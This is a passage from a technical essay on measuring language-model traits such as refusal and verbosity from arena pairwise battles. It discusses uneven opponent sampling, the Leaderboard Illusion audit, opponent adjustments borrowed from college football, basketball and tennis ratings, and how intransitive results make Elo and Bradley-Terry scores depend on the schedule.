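Arena counters uneven sampling mainly by giving more weight to votes from rare pairs. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair. The Bradley-Terry fit then estimates the scores it would have produced if every pair had met equally often. Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, and LMArena later published the code.

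Similar weighting would help a trait profile. In the refusal example, counting opponents C and D equally puts A and B back in the right order.

Reweighting battles so that each opponent counts equally makes the average less precise. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another. After reweighting, each vote from the smaller group counts nine times as much as one from the larger group. If individual results vary equally in both groups, the 1,000 battles give about as precise an average as 360 battles split evenly between the two opponents. On Arena's leaderboard, reweighting also widened the margins of error, and more models tied.

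Arena states that, thanks to reweighting, its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. I would read that claim narrowly.

Weighting by pair works only for pairs that had some chance of meeting. If Arena retired one model before another arrived, the two never met, so there are no votes to weight. The Bradley-Terry model fills these gaps by assuming that a single scale fits every pair. When that assumption fails, the selection weights affect the ratings. Weighting by pair also doesn't correct for differences in the prompts.

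### The audit by Singh and colleagues

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about 2 million battles to audit 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the team began the audit after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports the largest share of a day's battles that included any one model from each company. It was 34 percent for both Google and OpenAI, 22 percent for xAI, 17.9 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka. These peaks come from a sample of 5,800 battles over about three months, or roughly 65 a day. Chance inflates peaks in samples this small, especially for companies with many models, but it is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between Reka and the two highest companies.

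In its reply, Arena attributes the imbalance to showing the best models more often, whoever made them, and says that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. The two sides disagree about whether this is fair, but the motive makes no difference to a behavioural profile, because the opponent pools are uneven either way.

The paper and LMArena are also closer on the overall share of open models than their exchange suggests. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent and put the true share at 40.9 percent. The paper's current figures are 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6 percent. The two totals may not measure the same thing, because LMArena describes its figure as the share of battles that involve an open model, and each battle has two models.

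The most contentious finding was about private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, which is an approximate method. Meta's tests came just before the release of Llama 4, whose arena version wrote longer answers than the public version in nearly every comparison. If the other variants were equally wordy, every model that met them that month would have looked terser than usual.

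Singh and colleagues also found that Arena removes battles with private models from the datasets it publishes. A profile built from the public data is therefore based on a different pool of opponents from the one users saw.

A developer that tests many variants can release only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive.

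Much of this gap comes from counting different things. The simulated variants differ in true quality, so picking the best one brings a real gain as well as some luck. Arena counts only the luck and considers the real gain a useful service to developers. In a live test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, as Arena pointed out. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a chance difference this small can still change a model's rank.

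### What happens when models leave

Arena may retire a model when its developer withdraws it, when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer better and cheaper alternatives. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models were receiving almost no battles in the period they studied, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The 205 included 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones, a small gap compared with the overall turnover. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy refers to a public list.

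Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against models missing from the leaderboard, such as retired ones, still help to determine the ratings of those that remain. This makes good use of old votes, as long as the old results would still hold on today's prompts.

Singh and colleagues tested that condition in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B had a 90 percent chance of beating D on the first kind but only a 20 percent chance on the second. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 gradually moved towards the second. When all four models took part throughout, the Bradley-Terry fit reflected their results across both kinds. When D left halfway, A and D ranked too low and B and C too high. D left before the tasks that suited it became common, so later losses to D did not offset B's early wins.

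In another simulation, seven models with known ratings from 1,000 to 1,450 played 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the correct order when all of them could meet, but misplaced four of the seven when restrictions on pairing split up the network of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit has a unique, finite solution only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

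These simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much removals distorted Arena's. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates and restrictions themselves, and they argue only that Arena's real network could become disconnected. The changing tasks are a bigger concern for trait profiles, because they cause problems even when every model remains linked to the others.

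### Compar:IA and SEAL Showdown

Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, mixes several pairing rules in one dataset. It opened in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers, whose languages and habits are covered less in mostly English data. By February 2026 it had gathered over 250,000 votes, and about 89 percent of its data was in French, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

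Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the platform in which the user picked a winner. The votes came from four modes:

| How the pair came about | Share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| Random pair | 72% |
| Pair chosen by the user | 19% |
| Large model against small model | 8% |
| Small-model mode | 2% |

More than a quarter of the votes come from pairs that somebody chose on purpose (the shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding). Users who choose a pair probably favour models they have heard of, and may ask questions on which they expect those models to differ. In the large-against-small mode, small models face only large ones.

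Zilinskas and colleagues found that the model in the first position won close to half the time in every mode. This rules out a strong advantage for either side of the screen, but it doesn't show whether models faced comparable opponents. An evaluator could remove the users' choice of opponents by keeping only the random pairs, which would leave roughly 99,000 votes, but each model would still meet only the models available at the time.

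SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, gives the user's preferences a larger role. People chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from that model and one from a sampled opponent, with both names hidden. The conversation continues from the winning answer, and the application encourages the user to switch to the model that wrote it.

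Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company tries to keep popular models from dominating battles. The company first draws a set of model pairs using the rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed, then waits for users who are chatting with one of the two models in a pair. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in the application, but battles were spread more evenly across models than chats were.

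Even choosing opponents at random would not make these comparisons equivalent. If programmers favour one model and students another, each model will meet its opponents on a different mix of questions. The user's current model also wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI adds a term to its ratings for any general advantage of being the current model, but a single term can't correct for differences between the models' users.

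Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10 percent of ordinary single-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. It reports that models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage in the votes, and it now adjusts its ratings for this.

### When opponents, users and prompts change together

Models active in different months face different prompts as well as different opponents, because Chatbot Arena's prompts changed considerably as its audience grew. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Russian rose from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2 percent by January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations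 also became more common.

This creates confounding, where several possible causes change together and the data can't separate their effects. For example, a model might consistently refuse 1 percent of everyday prompts and 11 percent of sensitive ones. In an early period, 10 percent of prompts are sensitive, and the opponents refuse 2 percent of everyday prompts and 22 percent of sensitive ones. In a later period, 30 percent of prompts are sensitive, and the new opponents refuse no everyday prompts and 5 percent of sensitive ones. The table gives the model's strength on refusal for each combination of prompt mix and opponents.

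| | Early prompts | Late prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Early opponents | -0.020 | -0.040 |
| Late opponents | +0.015 | +0.025 |

The arena records only the top-left and bottom-right results. The score rises from -0.020 to +0.025 between them, which makes the model seem more cautious even though its behaviour never changed. The missing results would show that the late opponents raised the score and that the extra sensitive prompts widened any existing gap, lowering the score against the early opponents and raising it against the late ones.

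An evaluator who knew that this model had stayed the same could use it to measure the total shift, 0.045. But subtracting that shift from another model's later score would work only if that model's refusal rate also rose by 10 percentage points between everyday and sensitive prompts.

Users can affect arena votes through the questions they ask and through their taste in answers. When a single AI annotator labels traits, differences in users' taste don't affect the labels, because the same annotator judges every pair. The labels still depend on the users' questions and, in longer conversations, on their later messages.

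### Why more votes do not solve the problem

Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes across its leaderboards. That much data can make random error very small, but collecting more votes under the same pairing rule does not remove the distortion that the rule introduces.

In the refusal example, unequal pools make B appear more cautious than A by 1.2 percentage points, although A refuses more often. If refusals are independent and each model has 1,000 battles, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and a careful evaluator would call the result inconclusive. With 100,000 battles each, the standard error drops to 0.17 points, so the wrong order is about seven standard errors from a tie and looks certain.

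New votes can narrow the margins of error while making models less comparable. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles taken from ordinary chats, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena noted that these battles make rankings settle faster but also shift the mix of prompts. A model that left before March 2026 has no such battles.

Many votes also come from repeated prompts, so the evidence is less varied than the vote count suggests. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicate prompts from 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from the arena cut the total by about 20 percent on average. Arena now limits how often its most common prompts can count, which filters out around 10 percent of votes.

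Additional battles help when they supply a missing comparison. For example, an arena could bring back a retired model to face current opponents on current prompts. A few hundred such battles could be more informative about the two periods than another million votes among the models already in the arena.

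## Can opponent adjustments from sport correct the profile?

Sports statisticians have spent decades comparing teams that never play each other. A college football team with ten wins may be excellent or may have played weak opponents, and its record alone doesn't show which. Analysts call the overall difficulty of a team's opponents its strength of schedule.

An arena's battles are more like a college football season than a professional league's. *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method* reports that American college football's top division had 117 teams, each playing about 11 games. A full round robin would have taken 6,786 games, roughly ten times as many as the teams played. Professional leagues have fewer teams and more games, so every team meets a fair sample of the others and a plain winning percentage works well enough.

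### Ratings that include the opponents

Massey (1997), in *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*, gives each team a rating r and assumes that the expected margin of victory equals the difference between two ratings:

$$E[\text{margin of A over B}] = r_A - r_B$$

No set of ratings explains every score, so he chooses the ones with the smallest total squared error. For each team, the solution satisfies

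$$r_i = \text{average margin of } i + \text{average rating of } i\text{'s opponents}$$

In Massey's invented four-team league, the Linear Aggressors outscored their opponents by 1.67 points per game. Adding their opponents' average rating of -0.42 gives them a rating of 1.25. The method also compares teams that never met. The Beast Squares, rated 2.375, should beat the Likelihood Loggers, rated -1.125, by 3.5 points.

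Colley uses only wins and losses, partly because counting margins rewards teams for running up the score against weak opponents. He starts from a modified winning percentage, one plus the wins divided by two plus the games, which gives a team 1/2 before its first game and 2/3 after one win. He then adjusts this for the ratings of the teams it played. With n for the number of games, w for wins and l for losses, the ratings solve

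$$(2 + n_i)\,r_i - \sum_{\text{games of } i} r_{\text{opponent}} = 1 + \frac{w_i - l_i}{2}$$

This is closer to trait labels, which show only which answer has more of a trait. If we measure each rating from 1/2, Colley's equations are Massey's with a win worth half a point and 2 added to each team's number of games. The added 2 pulls every rating towards the average. If two teams play only each other and the same one always wins, the gap between their ratings is 0.25 after one game and 0.45 after ten, and it approaches 0.5 as they keep playing.

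Statisticians call this pull ridge shrinkage, and basketball analysts rely on it heavily. A player's plus-minus is the team's points minus the other side's points while that player is on the court, so it depends on nine other people. Adjusted plus-minus estimates a separate contribution β for each player from stretches of play without substitutions:

$$y_s = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in \text{home}} \beta_i - \sum_{j \in \text{away}} \beta_j + e_s$$

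Here $y_s$ is the home side's margin per 100 possessions in stretch s, $\beta_0$ is the home advantage and $e_s$ is the error. The ridge version minimises

$$\sum_s n_s e_s^2 + \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2$$

where $n_s$ is the number of possessions and λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. Without the second term, two teammates who nearly always play together can get wildly different scores, because the data hardly show which of them deserves the credit. The model assumes that contributions simply add up, whoever else is on the court. Language models in a battle have no teammates, which makes their case simpler, but some of them have very few battles, and shrinkage affects those the most.

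### Serve statistics in tennis

Tennis is a closer parallel because the share of points a player wins on serve, like a trait score, depends partly on the opponent. A high share can mean that the server is brilliant or that the returner is hopeless, which *Identifying Surprising Performances with Prediction Intervals* (2019) calls tennis's "non-identifiability problem". One match isn't enough to tell which, but each player's results against other opponents can help.

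Barnett and Clarke (2005), in *Combining player statistics to predict outcomes of tennis matches*, use published averages to predict how two particular players will serve against each other. Spanias (2014), in *Professional Tennis*, describes their formula, which gives the share of points that player i should win when serving to player j:

$$f_{ij} = f_t + (f_i - f_{av}) - (g_j - g_{av})$$

In this formula, $f_i$ is the share of points player i usually wins on serve, and $g_j$ is the share player j usually wins when returning. The tour-wide averages of these shares are $f_{av}$ and $g_{av}$, and $f_t$ is the average share won on serve at the tournament. Suppose servers at a tournament win 64 percent of points, the server is 3 percentage points better than average and the returner is 2 percentage points better than average. The formula predicts that the server will win 64 + 3 - 2 = 65 percent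 of points.

The formula assumes that the two players' advantages add up the same way in every pairing. It also treats each player's average as if it came from matches against average opponents, which is doubtful. Spanias explains that strong players advance through tournaments and meet opponents of every standard, while weaker players often lose early to someone much better. The formula adjusts for the next opponent but not for the earlier opponents who affected each player's average.

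The problem with a behavioural profile comes entirely from the opponents each model has already met. In the refusal example, models A, B, C and D refuse 10, 4, 2 and 20 percent of prompts. Suppose A has met only D (giving A a strength of -0.10), B has met only C (+0.02 for B), and C has also met D (-0.18 for C), with the same number of battles in each pair. The average strengths are then -0.10 for A, +0.02 for B, -0.10 for C and +0.14 for D.

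A simple correction adds the average strength of a model's opponents to the model's own strength. This gives A +0.04 and B -0.08, which puts them in the right order. But D also gets +0.04, although it refuses twice as often as A, and B falls below C. Repeating the correction puts B back above A, and further rounds keep switching the two. Solving for all the scores at once avoids this switching.

### Comparing players through common opponents

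Knottenbelt, Spanias and Madurska (2012), in *A common-opponent stochastic model for predicting the outcome of professional tennis matches*, take a different approach and use only opponents that both players have faced. For each common opponent C, they calculate player A's advantage over player B as

$$\Delta_C = \big[s(A,C) - (1 - r(A,C))\big] - \big[s(B,C) - (1 - r(B,C))\big]$$

where s is the share of points a player won on serve against C, and r is the share won when returning C's serve. Each bracket is a player's share of points won on serve minus C's share.

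Spanias applies this to Andy Murray's match against Leonardo Mayer at the 2013 US Open. Both had recently played Juan Martin Del Potro. Against him, Murray won 59 percent of points on serve and 33 percent on return, while Mayer won 59 and 27 percent. Del Potro therefore won 67 percent of his own service points against Murray and 73 percent against Mayer. Murray's bracket is 59 - 67 = -8 and Mayer's is 59 - 73 = -14, so Murray has an advantage of 6 percentage points.

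The method then assumes that a typical professional wins 60 percent of points on serve, applies the advantage to that figure and calculates the probability of winning the match. It repeats this for the other common opponents and averages the results. The estimates for Murray, who won by three sets to one, ranged from 15 percent to near certainty and averaged 88 percent. This wide range shows why a few common opponents are not enough.

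The equivalent for a trait is to subtract B's strength against C from A's strength against C. For refusal on the same prompts, this gives the true difference between A and B because C's own rate cancels. The method still relies on an advantage over a third player carrying over to a direct meeting. Spanias says tennis is only partly transitive, so this won't always hold.

The method also discards a lot of data. With three months of past results, Spanias could predict only 3,484 of 7,938 matches. With 24 months, he could predict 7,000. In the refusal example, A has met only D and B has met only C, so the method can't compare A and B because they share no opponent. Spanias suggests extending the method to players linked through a longer chain of opponents, which is close to what Massey's equations do automatically.

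In his tests on professional matches, using 24 months of data, a model that ignored the opponent's returning picked the winner 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for Barnett and Clarke's method and 65.8 percent for the common-opponent method. Opponent adjustment probably explains only part of this improvement, because the better methods also use information about how well each player returns.

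*Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction* (Kovalchik, 2016) compared 11 published methods, including both of these, on 2,395 matches from the 2014 season. Given a year of earlier results, a version of Elo and regressions on player rankings were the most accurate. Elo uses every match, whether or not the two players share an opponent. This mildly supports using the whole network of results, although forecasting a winner is a different task from measuring a trait.

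### An adjusted score for each trait

To carry Massey's method over to language models, an evaluator can give each model a single score θ for a trait and choose the scores so that their differences match the measured strengths. Some pairs have more battles or less variable results, so the fit should give them more weight. With $s_{ij}$ for the strength of model i against model j and $\text{SE}_{ij}$ for its standard error, the adjusted scores minimise

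$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{\big(s_{ij} - (\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)^2}{\text{SE}_{ij}^2}$$

In the refusal example, the three measured pairs give three equations:

$$\theta_A - \theta_D = -0.10, \qquad \theta_B - \theta_C = 0.02, \qquad \theta_C - \theta_D = -0.18$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. The third equation then gives D a score of 0.18, the first gives A 0.08, and the second gives B 0.02. A is above B again, and the gaps between the four scores match the gaps between the true refusal rates. The absolute rates remain unknown, because the results would be the same if all four models refused 30 percentage points more often.

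The main cost is precision. Each battle counts as +1, -1 or 0, so the standard error of a pair's strength over N independent battles is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{relevance} - \text{strength}^2}{N}}$$

The table gives the standard errors for 200 battles per pair, assuming that one model's refusals don't depend on another's.

| Pair | Strength | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | -0.10 | 0.035 |
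| B against C | +0.02 | 0.017 |
| C against D | -0.18 | 0.030 |
| A against B (not measured) | +0.06 | 0.025 |

The estimated gap between A and B depends on all three measured pairs. Their squared errors add up, so the gap's standard error is about 0.05, twice that of a direct comparison. An estimate of 0.06 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is too little evidence to conclude that A refuses more than B. Matching the precision of 200 direct battles would take about 760 battles for each of the three pairs, or nearly 2,300 in total.

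This penalty comes from using new prompts for every pair. If all four models answered the same 200 prompts once, and a perfect annotator compared those same answers in each pair, the refusals of C and D would cancel out and the indirect gap between A and B would equal the direct one. Ordinary arena battles use separate prompts, so the refusals don't cancel out in this way.

With three pairs and four models, the scores fit the measured strengths perfectly, even if the assumption behind them is wrong. Comparing A and B directly would test the assumption, since the result should match the indirect estimate apart from sampling error. If it does, the fit can combine the two estimates, with about 79 percent of the weight on the direct result, which lowers the standard error from 0.025 to 0.023.

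A rare trait can give a pair infinite weight. For example, if neither model refuses anything in 50 battles, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The same happens when one model wins every battle. A simple fix is to add a few imaginary battles with mixed results to each pair before calculating the standard errors, much as Colley starts every team at 1/2. Weighting pairs by their number of battles also works, but uses the data less efficiently.

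### Why every model needs a link to the others

Once the evaluator has fixed the zero point, Massey's method has a unique solution only if a chain of opponents connects every pair of teams. His example is American baseball before its two major leagues began playing each other in the regular season. Results within each league were enough to rank its own teams, but not to tell which league was stronger. Similarly, Colley leaves out games against teams from lower divisions because too few results connect those teams to the rest.

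Removing the C-D battles from the refusal example would split it into two such leagues. A would still score 0.10 below D, and B would still score 0.02 above C, but any gap between A and B would fit the data equally well.

A link based on few battles causes nearly as much trouble. If C and D had only 20 battles, the standard error of the A-B gap would be about 0.10. Even a million battles in each of the other two pairs would only reduce it to about 0.095. When only a few models connect last year's arena with this year's, the comparison between the two periods is about as reliable as those models' results.

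Bradley-Terry ratings also require that, however the models are split into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other. A model that wins all its battles would therefore get an infinite rating. Strength cannot exceed +1, so an adjusted trait score stays finite even for such a model.

### What shrinkage does to rarely compared models

Ridge shrinkage adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the fit, with zero as the average score. This stops a model with only a few battles from reaching the top or bottom of the ranking by luck. It also makes rarely compared models look more average than they are.

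Suppose the opponents' scores are well established and the penalty has as much influence as 100 battles. A model's expected score is then its true distance from the average multiplied by N/(N + 100), where N is its number of battles. A model that refuses 11 percentage points more than average will typically score about 0.02 after 20 battles. A model that refuses only 3 points more than average will score about 0.03 after 10,000 battles, so it will seem to refuse more than the first. The scores again depend on how often the arena selected each model.

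Shrinkage can also hide a missing link. If we remove the C-D battles and apply a very small penalty, the fit returns -0.05 for A, +0.05 for D, +0.01 for B and -0.01 for C. The software gives no error message, but B appears to refuse 0.06 more than A, the reverse of the true gap. This happens because the penalty gives the two disconnected groups, A-D and B-C, the same average. An evaluator should check that the network is connected before applying any shrinkage.

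Running more battles is the better way to reduce uncertainty in scores. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer. The arena uses a penalised Bradley-Terry fit, but it also favours agents with few battles when selecting which agents to compare. Every eligible agent can still be selected in each draw. For a trait profile, publishing the number of battles and the unshrunk score beside the shrunk one would also help readers spot a model that looks average only because it has little data.

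### Adding the type of prompt

Massey adjusts for home advantage by adding a fixed number of points for the home team. If A's rating is 20, B's is 18 and playing at home is worth 4 points, A should win by 6 at home and lose by 2 away. The same kind of adjustment can correct for an annotator that favours whichever answer comes first.

The type of prompt needs a different treatment. A sensitive question can make both models more likely to refuse, and an effect of equal size on both sides cancels out of their difference. The adjustment has to allow each model to react differently. One way is to fit a separate score for each type of prompt, k, and then average them using a standard mix of prompts, with $p_k$ for the share of each type:

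$$s_{ij}^{(k)} \approx \theta_i^{(k)} - \theta_j^{(k)}, \qquad \theta_i = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_i^{(k)}$$

In the earlier example, A refuses 2 percent of everyday prompts and 18 percent of sensitive ones, B refuses 0 and 8 percent, and C refuses 0 and 4 percent. Setting C's score to zero for both types of prompt gives the following scores.

| Model | Everyday prompts | Sensitive prompts | Half of each |
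|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The evaluator chooses the standard mix of prompts, and that choice affects the size of the gaps. If 90 percent were everyday prompts, A would score 0.032 and B 0.004. The evaluator can at least apply the same mix to every model, whereas the mix differs between models in an arena's raw battles.

The method needs enough battles to estimate each model's score on each type of prompt. If A met C only on everyday prompts and B met C only on sensitive ones, A's score for sensitive prompts and B's score for everyday prompts would be missing. Each type of prompt needs its own connected network of battles, unless the evaluator assumes that models react to it similarly. A compromise is to give each model one general score plus a correction for each type, and to shrink the corrections towards zero when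 there are few battles.

Predicting tennis matches involves a similar problem with court surfaces, since some players do much better on clay than on grass. Spanias tried using only past matches on the same surface. With 12 months of data, this cut the number of matches that Barnett and Clarke's method could predict from 7,211 to 6,501, and its accuracy fell from 67.3 to 65.5 percent. The two accuracy figures cover different sets of matches, but they suggest that using only the most relevant data can make predictions less accurate if too little data remains.

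Prompts are also harder to sort into categories than courts. Medical questions and requests for help with hacking may both count as sensitive, yet a model might answer all of the first kind and refuse all of the second. If its battles contain more of one kind than another model's do, the adjusted scores will still be biased.

### Traits that do not add up

The additive fit suits refusal, but for length and other traits that come in degrees, strength saturates as the gap grows.

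Massey noticed a version of this problem in lopsided games. If A should beat B by 30 points and B should beat C by 30, his method predicts that A will beat C by 60, which he considers unrealistic. Adding strengths in the same way can predict impossible values. On the bell-curve scale used earlier for verbosity, a model at level 3 has a strength of +0.52 against one at level 2, which has +0.84 against one at level 0. Adding these predicts +1.36 for the level 3 model against the level 0 model, but the actual value is +0.97, and strength can't exceed +1.

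Massey's remedy was to give less credit for each extra point in a big win. Strength has already squeezed large differences together, so the evaluator needs to stretch them out again. Under the bell-curve assumption, the conversion is

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + \text{strength}}{2}\right)$$

This turns +0.52 into 1 and +0.84 into 2, which add up to 3. Converting 3 back gives the correct strength of +0.97. The standard errors need converting too, because a small error in a strength near +1 becomes a large error in d. The formula gives infinity at exactly +1, so a model that always writes the longer answer needs some closer opponents to get a useful score.

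The same conversion would be a mistake for refusal, where raw strengths are already additive. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the battles in which only one model refused would also be risky, because its scores are additive if the models refuse independently but often not if they tend to refuse the same prompts. Evaluators therefore have to choose the scale separately for each kind of trait.

Sometimes no conversion works. In the earlier example of models X and Y, X scored +1 against the 200-word opponent and -1 against the 500-word one, while Y scored -0.2 against both. X is therefore 1.2 above Y when both are compared with the 200-word opponent, but 0.8 below Y when both are compared with the 500-word one.

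An additive fit estimates a single gap between X and Y. With equal weight on the two opponents, it puts X 0.2 above Y, which happens to match their direct comparison. If both models have three times as many battles against the 500-word opponent as against the other, and the fit weights pairs by their number of battles, it puts X 0.3 below Y. The adjusted order therefore depends on the opponent pool, as the unadjusted order did.

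## What happens to ratings when no single scale fits every pair?

Opponent adjustment failed for models X and Y because no pair of scores could match all their results. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove more generally that players' final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, however many games they play, unless one number per player fits the results of every pair exactly. Bradley-Terry ratings have the same problem because they estimate the same scores.

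### Three models in a circle

The problem is easiest to see in a cycle. Suppose three new models, A, B and C, each pick one of three answer lengths at random, regardless of the prompt.

| Model | Possible lengths in words | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 400 or 900 | 500 |
| B | 100, 600 or 800 | 500 |
| C | 300, 500 or 700 | 500 |

In a comparison of A with B, nine combinations of lengths are equally likely, and A writes more in five of them. A's 200-word and 400-word answers are longer than only B's 100-word answer, but its 900-word answer is longer than any of B's. Likewise, B writes more than C in five of nine combinations, and C writes more than A in five of nine.

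Odds of 5 to 4 correspond to a lead of about 39 Elo points. A single scale would therefore have to put A 39 points above B, B 39 above C, and C 39 above A, which is impossible.

If the only battles are A-B and B-C, the ratings fit the results perfectly and put A about 78 points above C. If the only battles are A-C and B-C, the ratings also fit perfectly but put A 39 points below C. The additive fit to strengths from the previous section has the same problem. Each model has a strength of +0.11 against the next, so the fit puts A 0.22 above C with the first set of battles and 0.11 below C with the second.

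### The equation that fixes the final scores

Hamilton and colleagues describe a competition with two tables of numbers. The first, P, contains the true probability $P_{ij}$ that player i beats player j, with no draws. The second, the selection matrix Q, contains the selection weights. Both tables stay fixed. The expected change in player i's Elo rating r after a game is then

$$E[\Delta r_i] = K\sum_j Q_{ij}\big(P_{ij} - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

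where $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ is the chance of winning that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the two ratings.

Elo ratings never stop moving, because every game changes two of them. Hamilton and colleagues therefore define the final Elo scores as the ratings at which the expected change is zero for every player. This gives what they call the stability equation:

$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\,P_{ij} = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

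The left side is the player's actual share of wins, and the right side is the share that the ratings predict. The two must match in total but can differ for individual opponents. A rating can predict too many wins against one opponent as long as it predicts too few against another, and Q determines how much each error counts.

The next table gives the final scores for the three models under five schedules, in Elo points and with the average set to zero.

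| Share of battles (A-B, B-C, A-C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, none | +39 | 0 | -39 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | +21 | 0 | -21 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None, 50%, 50% | -39 | +39 | 0 |
| 50%, none, 50% | 0 | -39 | +39 |

In the second row, every pair meets, but A is still rated 42 points above C, even though C writes the longer answer in most of their battles. The ratings predict that A will write more than B 53 percent of the time, close to the true 56 percent. The error is largest for A and C, the pair with the fewest battles. The ratings predict that A will write more than C 56 percent of the time, but the true figure is 44 percent.

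Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fits behave this way in general. When the model is wrong, the fit converges to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation of the true probabilities, with each pair's error weighted by how often that pair is compared.

Arena's reweighting would restore the three-way tie in the second row but not in the first, where A and C never met.

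### Why two schedules give different scores

Results are additive if some set of scores satisfies $\ell_{ij} = r_i - r_j$ for every pair, where $\ell_{ij} = \ln\big(P_{ij}/(1-P_{ij})\big)$ is the pair's log-odds. Those scores then predict every pair correctly, so they solve the stability equation under any schedule. In their main theorem, Hamilton and colleagues prove that if the results are not additive, at least two selection matrices give different final scores.

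Their proof uses schedules so sparse that the equation is easy to solve. If each player is a point and a line joins any two who play each other, these schedules are spanning trees, which connect all the players without forming any loops. A player at the end of a branch has only one opponent, so its predicted wins match its real wins only if the gap between the two ratings equals the pair's log-odds. The same must then be true of the next pair along the branch, and so on through the tree. Once one player's rating is set to zero, each other player's rating is the sum of the log-odds along the only path to that player.

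If the results are not additive, two paths between some pair of players, i and j, have different totals. One spanning tree can include the first path and another the second. In each tree, the rating gap between i and j equals the total along the path, so the two schedules produce different ratings, which proves the theorem. In the length example, the direct path from C to A totals -39 points and the path through B totals +78.

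The proof uses schedules in which most pairs never meet, but the problem can arise without them. The final scores change smoothly with the selection weights, so gradually changing one schedule into the other takes the gap through every value in between. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of all scores that some schedule can produce the game's "Elotope", which is a single point when results are additive.

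### Why the ratings still look settled

The stability equation for a given schedule has exactly one solution if the schedule links all the players directly or through others, no result is certain, and the ratings average zero. Hamilton and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a solution exists. Under this theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The theorem applies because the expected Elo changes bring ratings closer together when they are extremely far apart, so a large enough ball of possible ratings maps into itself.

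They prove uniqueness with a geometric argument, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose there are two solutions, and take the player whose rating drops the most from the first to the second. Its lead over each opponent is at least as large in the first solution as in the second. Its predicted wins are the same in both, so each opponent's rating must differ between the solutions by the same amount as its own. Repeating this argument for those opponents, and then for theirs, shows that all the ratings differ by one constant. Both sets of ratings average zero, so the constant is zero and the solutions are identical.

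The effect of opponent choice on ratings is hard to notice, because repeating the comparisons with the same selection weights gives nearly the same scores. It shows up only when opponents are selected differently.

### Ordered results can still fail

Results can fail to be additive without containing a cycle. For example, i may tend to beat j, j to beat k, and i to beat k, but the log-odds of i beating k may not equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) distinguishes several levels of consistency.

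| Level | What must be true of i against k |
|---|---|
| Additive | Its log-odds equal the sum of the other two |
| Strongly ordered | i wins at least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two pairings |
| Moderately ordered | i wins at least as often as in the less one-sided of the other two pairings |
| Weakly ordered | i wins at least half the time |

Each level implies all the levels below it. Weak order is enough for a single ranking of all the players to agree with every pair. But the schedule can still affect the ratings unless the results are additive.

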